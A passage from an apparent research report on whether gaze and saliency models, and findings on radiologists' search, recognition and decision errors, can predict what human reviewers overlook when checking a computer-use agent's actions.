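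High scores for predicting where people look don't show that a model can predict what they neglect, largely because of how the metrics are calculated. NSS averages over fixated points only. In SIM and KL, a region that nobody looked at adds zero to the sum, whatever the model predicted for it. The model is penalised only because the share it assigned there is missing from other regions, and for a small region that penalty is tiny. If a model gives the donation box 2 per cent of the predicted gaze and nobody looks at it, SIM can still reach 0.98. AUC also hardly changes, as long as the places people did look at rank higher. CC counts every point, but a tick box is such a small part of a page that an error there has little effect on the score.

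Small controls can also disappear from the data. The blur that Song and colleagues used to match the UEyes maps spreads each fixation over a spot roughly 160 pixels wide, so the map can't show whether someone looked at a tick box or at the sentence beside it. OpenVAM shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels before processing it, so a 16-pixel tick box on a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide would end up about two pixels wide.

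Shares of total viewing time, like heatmaps, hide differences between viewers. If the order summary gets a tenth of all viewing time, every reviewer may have spent a tenth of their time on it, or one in ten may have studied it throughout while the others never looked at it. The heatmap is the same in both cases, but in the second, nine in ten reviewers would miss a wrong date in the summary.

People also differ in how much of an image they view in a given time. Sirotkina reports that museum visitors over 75 looked at much the same places as visitors aged 19 to 34, but their fixations lasted 23 per cent longer and they made 17 per cent fewer of them. A single map predicted both groups' gaze about equally well, but it couldn't show that the older visitors would have seen less of a picture that disappeared after a few seconds, as an agent's pages do.

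Researchers would need a different test to measure how well a saliency model predicts what viewers miss. They would first list the elements that matter on each page, such as the date, the total, the tick boxes and any notices. For each element, the model would predict the probability that a viewer fails to look at it before the page changes. Researchers would then use an eye tracker to record how many viewers never looked at it, testing only people and pages that were not in the model's training data. They would check how many of the elements that the model ranked as most neglected really were, and whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. If they were, about 70 per cent of viewers would skip the elements for which the model predicted 70 per cent.

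None of the comparisons above includes such a test. Jiang and colleagues came closest by measuring what proportion of the text, images and faces on a screen the predicted eye paths visited. That shows whether a model skips about as many elements as people do, but not whether it skips the same ones. The test would also need a simple baseline, such as the rule that people miss small elements in the lower right. A review interface wouldn't need a saliency model that couldn't beat that rule.

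## Whether the predictions hold when the viewer has a task

Most of the people whose gaze trained or tested these models had no task beyond looking. A reviewer has something to check, such as whether the tickets are for Saturday, and psychologists have long known that a task changes where people look. Guy Buswell in 1935 and Alfred Yarbus in 1967 reported that people's eyes moved over a picture differently when the instructions changed. *Predicting Visual Attention and Distraction During Visual Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Samiei and Clark, 2022) describes a later experiment in which viewers looked at faces when they had to work out the decade of a photograph, and at objects when they had to judge how wealthy the people in it were.

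In *Task-dependence in scene perception*, Backhaus, Engbert and colleagues (2019) call the two early demonstrations anecdotal but note that later experiments have often repeated the result. They also doubt that free viewing is free of tasks, because people without instructions probably set themselves a task that the researchers don't know.

### Counting animals and guessing countries

Backhaus and colleagues showed 32 students photographs, each for eight seconds. Depending on the instruction, the students guessed the country or the time of day, or counted the people or the animals. The guessing tasks were meant to resemble free viewing, and the counting tasks were meant to resemble search.

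The researchers then tested how well DeepGaze II, a saliency model built for free viewing, predicted each group's gaze. They compared the probability the model gave to the places people looked at with the probability those places would get from an even spread over the whole picture. A score of one bit per fixation means the model gave twice as much probability as the even spread, and zero means it gave the same amount. They calculated the same score for a prediction made from the gaze of other students with the same task.

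| Task | Gain from DeepGaze II (bits per fixation) | Gain from other students' gaze (bits per fixation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess the country | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Guess the time of day | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Count the people | 0.43 | 1.19 |
| Count the animals | −0.10 | 0.74 |

When students guessed the country, DeepGaze II gave the places they looked at about 1.7 times the probability that an even spread would. When they counted animals, it did slightly worse than an even spread, although their gaze was still predictable from that of other students counting animals, who looked at many of the same places.

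Saliency models don't always predict poorly when the viewer is searching for something. The result for counting people did not differ significantly from the results for guessing, probably because people and faces attract the eyes anyway and saliency models have learned this. A date in small print or a ticked box doesn't attract the eyes in the same way, so a reviewer's search is probably more like counting animals.

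The model may fail partly because of its built-in bias towards the centre of the picture, since students counting animals looked further from the centre than those who were guessing. In the first 0.4 seconds, however, the task made no measurable difference to how far from the centre people looked. A saliency model may therefore still be useful for predicting the first fixation or two after an agent opens a new page.

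Different tasks can also produce similar gaze. Where students looked while guessing the time of day predicted gaze in the country task and the people-counting task just as well. This makes it hard to infer someone's task from their gaze. Backhaus and colleagues mention one research group that failed to do so reliably and another that succeeded with the same recordings. Eye tracking in a review interface therefore couldn't show for certain what the user was checking.

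### Meaning and contrast

John Henderson and Taylor Hayes think that people look at whatever is informative, and that contrast models succeed mainly because informative things tend to have contrast. To test this, they introduced meaning maps in 2017. *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* (Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) explains the method. The researchers cut a photograph into many overlapping circles of two sizes. Crowd workers see one circle at a time, without the rest of the photograph, and rate how meaningful it is. The researchers then average and smooth the ratings to make a map in the same format as a saliency map.

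In Henderson, Hayes and colleagues' *Meaning Guides Attention during Real-World Scene Description* (2018), participants talked for up to 30 seconds about what someone might do in each of 30 scenes. The meaning map explained 46 per cent of the variation in where they looked, and a map of contrast explained 34 per cent. The two maps resembled each other, so the researchers also calculated how much of the variation each explained that the other did not. This was 17 per cent for meaning and 4 per cent for contrast, and the figure for contrast was not statistically significant. Meaning already explained more than contrast at the first fixation, 35 per cent of the variation against 11.

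The same held when meaning was irrelevant to the task. The 2019 review describes experiments in which people rated the brightness of a scene or counted its bright patches. After the researchers controlled for the overlap between the maps, only meaning explained where people looked.

These comparisons used contrast models, which predict gaze much less accurately than networks trained on recorded gaze. Henderson and colleagues reply that such networks reveal little about why people look where they do. That is a fair answer in psychology, but predicting what a reviewer will skip requires the more accurate model, whether or not it explains why.

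Meaning maps would also be awkward to use in a review interface. They need many human raters for each image, and an agent may open a new page every few seconds. The raters also don't know the viewer's goal. They would probably give a low rating to a small circle cut out around a donation box, although the box matters a lot to someone who asked for two tickets and nothing else. Henderson and colleagues suggest that future raters could judge how much each part of an image matters for a given goal, which would be closer to what a reviewer needs.

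### Novices and experts

Reviewers' experience may matter as much as their task. *Where Do Neurologists Look When Viewing Brain CT Images?* (Matsumoto, Terao and colleagues, 2011) compared 12 neurologists with 12 nurses, psychologists, medical students and others who knew something about the brain but had no training in reading CT scans. Each person viewed six images for 20 seconds each and tried to make a diagnosis.

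The researchers made saliency maps of the images with GBVS, the contrast model from the previous section. The first maps gave the highest values to the edge of the skull, where nobody looked, so they painted over the skull and ran the model again. On the corrected maps, the untrained viewers often looked at the places with the highest values, but the neurologists often didn't.

When the problem stood out, training made little difference to gaze. Both groups typically reached a large bleed within about half a second and looked at it for similar lengths of time. Another image showed a stroke, but its most salient spot was a harmless age-related calcium deposit, and only the untrained viewers concentrated on it. Nine of the 12 neurologists looked at an important but inconspicuous part of the damage, compared with three of the others.

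The neurologists took a median of 11.5 seconds to reach that part, which may be longer than an agent stays on a page. Looking longer at the right places didn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. On the two hardest images, only about half the neurologists got it right. The study is small, and the researchers judged by eye how well the saliency maps matched the neurologists' gaze, without calculating a score.

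Other research on experts supports this. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019) reviews evidence from radiology and other occupations that experts rely less on what stands out, and that their advantage over novices is largest when the target is inconspicuous. The evidence on radiologists' eye movements is mixed. In one study of chest X-rays, a nodule's conspicuousness did not affect how soon radiologists looked at it, but did affect how long they looked and whether they detected it. In another study, conspicuousness affected both the search and the decision.

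A saliency map should therefore predict a new reviewer's gaze better than an experienced one's. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of ticket purchases may look straight at the date and the total, even if neither stands out on the page. It isn't clear how quickly reviewers acquire such habits, or whether they keep them when an agent switches to an unfamiliar website.

### A formula from the cockpit

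Aviation psychologists needed to predict gaze in people who always have a task. A pilot divides attention between several instruments and the view outside. The SEEV model scores each of these areas by its salience, effort, expectancy and value:

P(A) = s·S − f·F + c·(X × V)

- S is salience, or how much the area stands out.
- F is effort, the work of moving the eyes or head there from the current position.
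- X is expectancy, or how likely the viewer thinks it is that new information will appear there.
- V is value, or how much that information matters to the task.

The lowercase letters s, f and c are weights that researchers choose or fit to data. P(A) stands for the probability of attention to area A, but the formula gives a score that can exceed 1. Dividing each area's score by the total converts it to a share of attention.

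The table applies the formula to a review screen with three areas. The ratings run from 0 to 3, all the weights are 1, and all the numbers are invented.

| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's moving cursor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 0 + 3 = 6 | 67% |
| Plan panel | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 − 2 + 4 = 3 | 33% |
| Pre-ticked donation box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 0% |

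The box has the highest value of the three, but the reviewer doesn't expect to find anything there, so the product of its value (3) and expectancy (0) is zero. If the designer made the box stand out more, raising its salience from 1 to 2, its share would rise to 10 per cent. If the reviewer learned that ticket sites sometimes tick boxes in advance, raising expectancy from 0 to 1, its share would rise to 25 per cent.

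This depends on multiplying expectancy by value. Some versions of SEEV add them instead. Adding the same ratings would give scores of 7, 3 and 3, and the unexpected box would get 23 per cent of the reviewer's attention instead of none. Anyone applying SEEV to reviewers would first have to find out from recorded gaze which version fits them.

Where pilots look in the cockpit broadly fits the model. Pilots flying by hand look far longer at the attitude display, which shows how the aircraft is tilted, than at anything else, and check the other main instruments in between. The attitude changes constantly and always matters, so its expectancy and value are both high.

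*Attentional models of multitask pilot performance using advanced display technology* (2004) describes an experiment in which 12 pilots flew a simulator while watching for other aircraft. They received information from air traffic control either by voice or on a cockpit display, and they performed modestly worse with the display. Reviewers who read an agent's written account beside its browser may have a similar drop in performance.

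Even a close fit to pilots' gaze would be limited evidence about reviewers, because pilots train for years to scan a few large instruments in fixed places, while a web page may have a hundred small elements in an unfamiliar layout. A model can also predict accurately how pilots divide their time without predicting whether they will notice something unexpected. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) developed N-SEEV, an extended version of SEEV, to predict when pilots miss unexpected, inconspicuous events away from the centre of gaze. They set out to validate it against miss rates from 25 studies. The comparisons of saliency models on interfaces did not include this kind of test.

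### Models that take the task as input

SEEV needs someone to rate every area by hand. Several newer models take only the image and the task as input.

The simplest task is finding a named object. Samiei and Clark built a network that receives a photograph and a sample picture of the target, such as a bottle or a clock. It learned from the gaze of people searching for 18 kinds of object, and reached an AUC of 0.95 and a CC of 0.72. These scores are high, but they used only the half of the photographs that contained the target. People tend to look at the target once they find it, so a network can predict many of the fixations just by locating it. The scores may not carry over to reviewers, who spend much of their time looking for problems that aren't there.

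Yuan and Li (2020), in *Modeling Human Visual Search Performance on Realistic Webpages*, studied a task closer to a reviewer's. Crowd workers had to find and click on a given link, button, image, input field or piece of text on a real web page. Yuan and Li collected 28,581 usable trials and trained a network to predict how long each search took. Targets took longer to find when they were lower on the page, smaller, or on a crowded page. Images were the easiest to find and plain text the hardest.

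The network explained 29 per cent of the variation in search time. A simple formula based on position, size, type of target and the number of elements on the page explained 27 per cent, and vertical position alone explained 23 per cent. A designer could therefore use the formula to predict search time almost as well as the network did. Yuan and Li also removed the roughly one in ten trials in which the worker clicked on the wrong thing, and the targets in those trials tended to be smaller. Those trials would have been the most useful ones for predicting what a reviewer will miss.

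*CHARTIST* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that simulates a person answering a question about a chart, such as which theme park had the most visitors. A language model, GPT-4o, keeps track of what the simulated person has read and chooses the next step, such as finding a label or reading the value of a bar. A second program, which learned through trial and error to reach the relevant places quickly, then moves the gaze. It receives sharp detail only near the point of gaze. The simulated person also forgets some of what they have read.

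Shi and colleagues compared Chartist with 183 recordings of people answering 12 questions about bar charts. They scored how similar the order of visits to the parts of the chart was, with 1 being a perfect match. Chartist scored between 0.38 and 0.41 against people, while two people typically scored between 0.45 and 0.49 against each other. DeepGaze III, which doesn't take the question into account, scored between 0.32 and 0.36 and put a third of its fixations on the title, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for people.

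Chartist predicted about 48 fixations per question, while people made about 89. Fewer than a fifth of people's fixations were on the parts the question was about. People also read other labels and kept going back to the same places, whereas Chartist's predicted fixations stayed on the task. A review interface that used Chartist to predict what a reviewer had missed would probably warn about regions the reviewer had already looked at. On interfaces, free-viewing models have the opposite fault of predicting attention where people don't look.

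Reviewers of coding agents also read code. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, trained a small language model to predict what share of their time programmers spend looking at each word. In two studies where programmers wrote descriptions of code, the predictions correlated with their actual gaze at 0.45 and 0.48. In a third study, where programmers looked for bugs, the correlation was only 0.25.

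Programmers who were looking for bugs also agreed least with each other. The correlation between one programmer's gaze and the others' was 0.21, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 in the description studies. Looking for bugs is the task most like a reviewer's job, so a reviewer's gaze may also be hard to predict. But the task may not be the only reason for the low agreement, because the programmers looking for bugs read C and the others read Java.

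More fundamentally, Su and McMillan's model cannot predict which words the programmers skipped, because its input includes the words they looked at. It can predict only how they divided their time among those words.

Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, present GazeX, which writes reports on chest X-rays and marks the region behind each finding. They trained it on the gaze of five radiologists, including its order. On 41 X-rays, GazeX's predictions of where radiologists would look agreed moderately with where they did look, at 0.62 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Between radiologists, gaze positions had average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. These are different measures, but they suggest that GazeX was close to the level of agreement among experts.

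GazeX probably benefits from the routine that radiologists learn in training, checking the airways, lungs, heart and diaphragm in a set order. Reviewers of computer-use agents have no such shared routine. GazeX also learned from gaze that the researchers had matched to findings in the radiologists' reports, so its training data contains little about places where a radiologist should have looked but didn't. Lee and colleagues have not yet measured whether radiologists miss fewer findings when they use GazeX.

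### Predicting a reviewer's neglect

The best argument for using these models is that a review interface already has the inputs they need: the task the user typed, such as "two tickets for Saturday", and the screenshot. A successor to Chartist could simulate a reviewer with that task and list the parts of the page the simulated gaze never reached. GazeX suggests that such predictions can come close to the agreement between experts, at least for a narrow job with a fixed routine. Even a free-viewing model might be adequate for predicting where a beginner looks, or where a reviewer looks in the first half second on a page.

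But the user's request describes only what the user thought to ask for. It doesn't mention donations, so a gaze model based on the request might correctly predict that the reviewer will ignore the donation box. It would also predict that the reviewer will ignore the logo, the footer and dozens of other harmless things. To pick out the box, the software would need to estimate how much each element matters, which is the value term in SEEV. Software that could do this reliably could flag the box without predicting gaze.

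Differences between people also make gaze harder to predict, as they do in free viewing. People needed an average of 89 fixations for one chart question, with a standard deviation of 57 to 69. An eye tracker would avoid this problem by recording what each reviewer looked at, but few reviewers are likely to have one.

Averages are more useful to a designer choosing between two layouts for a review interface. The designer only needs to know which layout leaves the date and the total unread more often, not what a particular reviewer will do. A task-driven model could rule out poor layouts with little effort before people test the rest.

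## Problems that are looked at and still missed

Even when a layout gets reviewers to look at the date, they may not notice that it is wrong. Radiologists have a similar problem. When a patient is diagnosed with lung cancer, doctors sometimes find the tumour on an older X-ray that a radiologist had passed as normal. The radiologist may never have looked at that part of the lung, or may have looked at the tumour and moved on. Since the 1970s, researchers have used eye tracking to find out which happens more often.

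### Search, recognition and decision

Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody published the best-known answer in 1978. They recorded radiologists' eye movements during a search of chest X-rays for nodules, small round spots that can be early lung cancer. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, explain how they classified the nodules that the radiologists missed:

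- In a search error, the radiologist's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule.
- In a recognition error, the gaze came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds. Kundel and colleagues took this to mean that the radiologist had not told the nodule apart from its background.
- In a decision error, the gaze stayed for longer. They took this to mean that the radiologist had noticed the nodule but wrongly dismissed it.

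About 30 per cent of the misses were search errors, 25 per cent recognition errors and 45 per cent decision errors. In the last two groups, which made up about 70 per cent of the misses, the radiologist had looked at the nodule or very near it.

A follow-up by the same three researchers gives some support to the distinction between recognition and decision. Looking at a nodule for more than 300 milliseconds did not further improve recognition, but it did make decisions more accurate. Recognition was also better when the gaze came within 2 degrees of the nodule, so radiologists saw nodules near the edge of the 2.8-degree circle less well, even though these count as looked at.

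Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, found even fewer search errors. They tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists on 45 chest X-rays with 33 nodules. The radiologists looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, half as long as they looked at the nodules they reported. They looked at about 65 per cent of the missed nodules for more than a second. In the full experiment, with seven radiologists and 81 nodules, the missed nodules were no less conspicuous than the others on a measure that combined size, contrast and edge sharpness. Manning and colleagues think the radiologists saw the nodules and mistook them for normal anatomy. With only four people tracked, the complete absence of search errors may be chance, but chance does not easily explain why they looked at the missed nodules for so long.

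Hospitals rarely have eye-tracking data, so they sort errors differently. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60 to 80 per cent of errors to perception, meaning the radiologist failed to identify something visible, and 20 to 40 per cent to misinterpretation. Perceptual errors include missing a nodule after looking at it as well as never looking at it.

### Different images, different misses

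According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), researchers traditionally thought that the three errors were about equally common in X-rays of bones, breasts and lungs. Newer kinds of image have more varied results, which Williams and Drew summarise:

| Images and target | Pattern of misses |
| --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, nodules | Decision errors most common, then recognition, then search |
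| Chest CT scans, nodules | Relatively few decision errors |
| Simulated flight through the bowel | Mostly recognition errors, almost no search errors |
| Breast tomosynthesis, masses | Mostly recognition errors |
| Breast tomosynthesis, microcalcifications | Search and recognition errors about equal |

In tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that produces a stack of slices through the breast, a mass is often large enough to notice from the corner of the eye, but microcalcifications are tiny specks that usually need a direct look. This probably explains why radiologists make more search errors with the specks, meaning that they never look directly at them. On a computer screen, the digits of a date and a ticked box are more like the specks than the masses.

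The simulated flight is the closest of these to watching an agent live, because the view keeps moving. One possible reason for the lack of search errors is that the flight moves each stretch of bowel wall past the middle of the screen. An agent doesn't center everything its reviewer needs to check. It may click a button in the middle of a page while the donation box is at the edge.

### Objections to the dwell cut-off

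Researchers disagree on how long a look has to last before a miss counts as a decision error. Brunyé and colleagues report that Kundel and colleagues set the limit at 600 milliseconds, but Williams and Drew give one second. A longer limit reclassifies some decision errors as recognition errors, but it doesn't change the number of search errors, which depends on the radius.

*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021) argues against any single time limit, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. The viewer's experience also matters. Williams and Drew cite a study of chest X-rays in which experts spent less time on nodules than trainees did, and more of the experts' misses were counted as recognition errors. But an expert who considers a nodule and rejects it within half a second has made a decision, even though the 600-millisecond rule classifies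 the miss as a recognition error.

Matthew Cain and colleagues recorded thousands of searches for letter Ts among Ls and used the data to set the viewing time that separates recognition errors from decision errors. It was about a quarter of the limit usually used in radiology. They also found little sign of a clear boundary between the two kinds of error. Their data better fit the idea that people gather evidence while looking at an item until they have enough to decide. A short look and a long look would then differ only in how much evidence the viewer has gathered. If this holds for reviewers, anything that makes a wrong date easier to judge at a glance should reduce both kinds of error.

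The newest objection comes from research on microsaccades, the mostly involuntary jumps of less than one degree that the eyes make during a fixation. In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 26 people, from complete beginners to senior radiologists, as they searched 148 chest X-rays. Each X-ray contained one nodule, and participants pressed a button while looking at where they thought it was.

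When participants found the nodule, their fixations on it contained microsaccades more often than their fixations elsewhere. This difference did not appear when they chose the wrong place. Longer fixations leave more time for microsaccades, so Alexander and colleagues also compared fixations of equal length, and the difference remained. They conclude that looking at a nodule for long enough is not sufficient to detect it.

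That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The comparison of equal fixations included only successful searches, because people had looked too rarely at the nodules they missed. It therefore doesn't compare found and missed nodules after equal viewing time. The experiment also didn't control the microsaccades, so they may help people notice a nodule, or people may make more of them once they have noticed something.

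### Scrolling through a scan

A computed tomography (CT) scan is a stack of cross-sections through the body, which the radiologist scrolls through. For *CT-ScanGaze*, Pham, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of two experienced radiologists as they read 909 scans. The average scan had about 145 slices and received 543 fixations, fewer than four per slice. The radiologists often went through the whole stack, then back and forth over suspicious areas.

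The targets can be very small. Williams and Drew mention a calculation that a nodule 4 to 10 millimetres wide takes up 0.01 per cent or less of a typical chest scan. A tick box of 16 by 16 pixels takes up about the same share (0.012 per cent) of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screenshot.

The best measurements of how much radiologists leave unexamined come from chest CT. The finding in the first section, that radiologists search about a quarter of the lung, is from Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015), *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*. They tracked the gaze of 13 radiologists reading 40 scans with 157 artificial nodules inserted, each 5 millimetres wide. They counted lung tissue as searched if it came within 50 pixels (about 3 centimetres) of the point of gaze. This radius was wide enough to include 990 of the 992 correct detections. The radiologists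 took a little over three minutes per scan.

Each radiologist's gaze came within range of between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules, and each radiologist found between 47 and 114. Those who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules, with a moderate correlation of 0.62.

One radiologist found 47 of the 100 nodules that came within range. This person missed the other 53 and a further 57 that never came within range, so 52 per cent of the misses were search errors. The radiologist who was best at recognising nodules found 103 of the 124 within range and missed 21, plus 33 outside it, so 61 per cent of the misses were search errors. Both shares are far above the 30 per cent that Kundel and colleagues found on X-rays. However, the nodules were in random places, so knowing where nodules usually grow would have helped these radiologists less than it does at work.

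Radiologists also differ in how they move through the stack. Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked 24 radiologists searching chest scans for nodules and described two strategies. "Scanners" look around one slice before moving slowly to the next. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one part of the lung and scroll quickly through the stack before moving to another part.

In Drew's study, drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules than scanners did (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, 2016). Scanners made more search errors, while a larger share of the drillers' misses were recognition errors. One advantage of drilling is that a nodule pops in and out of view as the slices go by, while a blood vessel seems to slide along. But the drillers were also more practised, reading about 45 chest scans a week compared with about 20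 for the scanners, according to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection* (2021). In scans of the abdomen and pelvis, drillers were no more accurate than scanners.

Zhang and Eckstein (2026), in *When to Drill and When to Scan*, suggest that the better strategy depends on the target. They asked 12 people to use each strategy to search for either a larger target that was visible from the corner of the eye or a small one that was not. Drilling worked better for the larger target when time was short, and scanning worked better for the small target when people had time for 80 fixations. Someone checking small print should therefore probably scan, going through one screenshot thoroughly before opening the next.

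In Drew's study, 20 of the 24 radiologists also missed a picture of a gorilla, much bigger than a nodule, that was spread over five slices of the last scan. Wu and Wolfe report that those who missed it looked directly at it for an average of 329 milliseconds, so most of these misses were apparently recognition errors. People easily saw the gorilla when they were not looking for nodules. Similarly, a reviewer looking for a date may look directly at a ticked donation box without registering it.

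### Stepping through screenshots

A reviewer who checks an agent's work afterwards also goes through a stack of images, but a much smaller one. The web tasks in HANSEL took about 12 steps on average, compared with 145 slices in a scan. The reviewer has time for more fixations on each image and will need them, because each image may hold several hundred words.

Screenshots also differ from one another more than slices of a lung scan do. Neighbouring slices look nearly identical, so anything that appears or disappears stands out. Two screenshots may show different websites, or the same page before and after scrolling, so drilling through them with the eyes on one spot would be useless in most places.

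Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which radiologists compared a mammogram with one taken two or three years earlier. The radiologists were about 15 per cent faster, and slightly more accurate, when the two images alternated in the same position than when they were side by side. If the agent stays on one page, a reviewer could alternate in the same way between the screenshots before and after a click to see what the click changed. This would reveal a wrong date that the agent selected, but not a donation box that the website had ticked in advance, because the box would look the same in both images.

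A CT scan also has no missing slices, while a trace can lack the states between batched actions. A nodule usually appears on several neighbouring slices, so the radiologist has more than one chance to see it, but the order summary with the wrong date may appear in only one screenshot.

Williams and Drew point out that a radiologist can make a search error in a scan either by never opening the slice with the nodule or by opening it without looking at the nodule. Reviewers can make the same two errors with screenshots. Review software can detect an unopened screenshot by logging the reviewer's clicks, but it would need an eye tracker to detect whether the reviewer looked at the order summary on an open one.

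### What remains of 100 misses

If reviewers' misses divided like those on chest X-rays, 30 of every 100 would be search errors, 25 recognition errors and 45 decision errors. An interface that got reviewers to look at every region of the screen could prevent at most the 30 search errors. The other 70 would remain unless the interface also improved recognition or judgement.

Even 70 is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers would notice every problem once their eyes reached it. If S is the number of search errors among the 100 misses and q is the proportion of problems that reviewers catch once they look at them, the number of misses left is:

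100 − S × q

The table uses the shares from chest X-rays and from the two radiologists in Rubin and colleagues' experiment.

| Source of the misses | S | q | Misses left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, if every look succeeds | 30 | 1.00 | 70 |
| Chest X-rays, with the lowest CT success rate | 30 | 0.47 | 86 |
| CT radiologist with the lowest success rate | 52 | 0.47 | 76 |
| CT radiologist with the highest success rate | 61 | 0.83 | 49 |

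Full coverage would therefore help the last radiologist most, because this person already recognises most of the nodules that come near the centre of gaze. For someone who often looks at problems without recognising them, an interface that ensured full coverage would prevent only about a quarter of the misses.

Likewise, an interface that helped reviewers to recognise everything they looked at could prevent up to 25 of the 100 misses, but the reviewers might still dismiss some of those problems. Better judgement could prevent up to 45. For example, an arrow pointing to the date on the museum's order page might get the reviewer to read "14 March", but it won't help a reviewer who has forgotten that the user asked for the 21st.

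People who look at more of an image don't necessarily miss less. Van der Gijp and colleagues describe an experiment in which novices learned one of three ways of viewing chest X-rays. Those taught to cover the whole image looked at more of it but performed worse than those taught an unsystematic approach. Telling an untrained reviewer to look at the whole screen may have the same result.

### Screens full of text

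The shares could be quite different for reviewers of computer-use agents, partly because the radiologists' definitions don't suit text. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, a radius of 2.8 degrees makes a circle about 6 centimetres across. On a checkout page, that circle might include the total, the donation box and the payment button. People can read letters only in a much narrower area, so a reviewer who read only the total would count as having looked at the donation box. Some search errors would then be misclassified as recognition errors.

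The time limit causes the opposite confusion. Fixations on search pages lasted about 232 milliseconds in Allawati and colleagues' experiment, and reading a short date may take only one or two fixations. A reviewer could read the date, wrongly accept it and move on in less than 600 milliseconds. The rule would label this error of judgement a recognition error.

Some of the difference would be real. On a chest X-ray, ribs and blood vessels overlap with the nodules, and it is often unclear what a grey patch is. CT removes much of this overlap, which may be why decision errors are less common there. Text on a screen is clearer still. Few reviewers will be unsure whether a number is a 14, so they may make fewer of the decision errors that radiologists make. Search errors may be more common, because an agent's trace contains collapsed steps, unopened screenshots and text that reviewers must scroll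 to see.

But reviewers also have to make judgements that radiologists don't. A reviewer who reads a date clearly can only tell whether it's right for this user by remembering or rereading the request. Looking longer at the agent's log doesn't help when the log is wrong, as it was for the pizza order.

To measure the shares for reviewers, researchers could put known errors into agents' traces and use regions the size of a line of text instead of a 6-centimetre circle. Instead of using the time limit, they could ask reviewers immediately after an approval which date the tickets were for. A reviewer who had looked at the date but couldn't name it would probably have made a recognition error. One who answered "14 March" but had approved the order anyway would have made a decision error, however briefly they had looked at the date.

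## Rare problems, second problems and unnoticed changes

A reviewer may catch a wrong date in the morning and miss the same error in the same place on the same page that afternoon. A saliency map of the page would be identical both times. The difference may depend on how rare errors have been that day, whether the reviewer has just found another one, what the reviewer was looking for, or how many requests came before.

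### Rare problems

An agent that buys the right tickets 99 times out of 100 gives its reviewer little practice at spotting wrong ones. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in untrained people searching for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, their miss rate was four times as high when 1 per cent of the pictures contained a target as when 50 per cent did. They could look at each picture for as long as they liked, so lack of time doesn't explain the misses.

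Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work also miss more problems when problems are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 to only 1 per cent or so. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, so half the mammograms they saw had cancer.

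The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers at work and 12 per cent in the session. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, and at least one found each of the other eight. The readers knew that the session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher at work, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have reduced misses there.

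Rarity seems mainly to change how much evidence people want before they report a target. Psychologists call this threshold the criterion, and they call the ability to tell targets from everything else sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards answering "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller.

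*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects and answer more quickly that there is no target. Rarity could therefore cause search errors as well as decision errors.

If reviewers behave in the same way, they will miss a larger share of an agent's errors as the agent improves. Suppose an agent gets 100 of every 1,000 orders wrong and the reviewer misses 12 per cent of those, so 12 wrong orders go through. A better agent gets 10 wrong, but the reviewer misses 30 per cent of them, so 3 go through. The agent makes a tenth as many errors, but a quarter as many go through. The miss rates are the radiologists', and the other figures are invented.

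### Planted problems

Airports add fake threats to the rare real ones. A system called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Many countries require the system, mainly to train screeners and check on them individually.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10 per cent of 250 displays. In another block, about half the students saw 50 planted displays scattered among the 250. Each planted display contained a T, which the program circled in red after the student answered. These students found more of the real Ts in the block with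 planted displays. The other students instead had a single burst of practice halfway through, which helped about as much.

A later experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students looking for either a T or an O among 24 letters. With planted targets, they found 75.6 per cent of the real ones, up from 68.0 per cent without them, and false alarms did not significantly increase. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8 to 12.5 per cent, because they looked earlier at letters resembling the target that the program planted most often. They didn't look at more of the letters. Planted targets had no clear effect on how often students looked at a target without identifying it.

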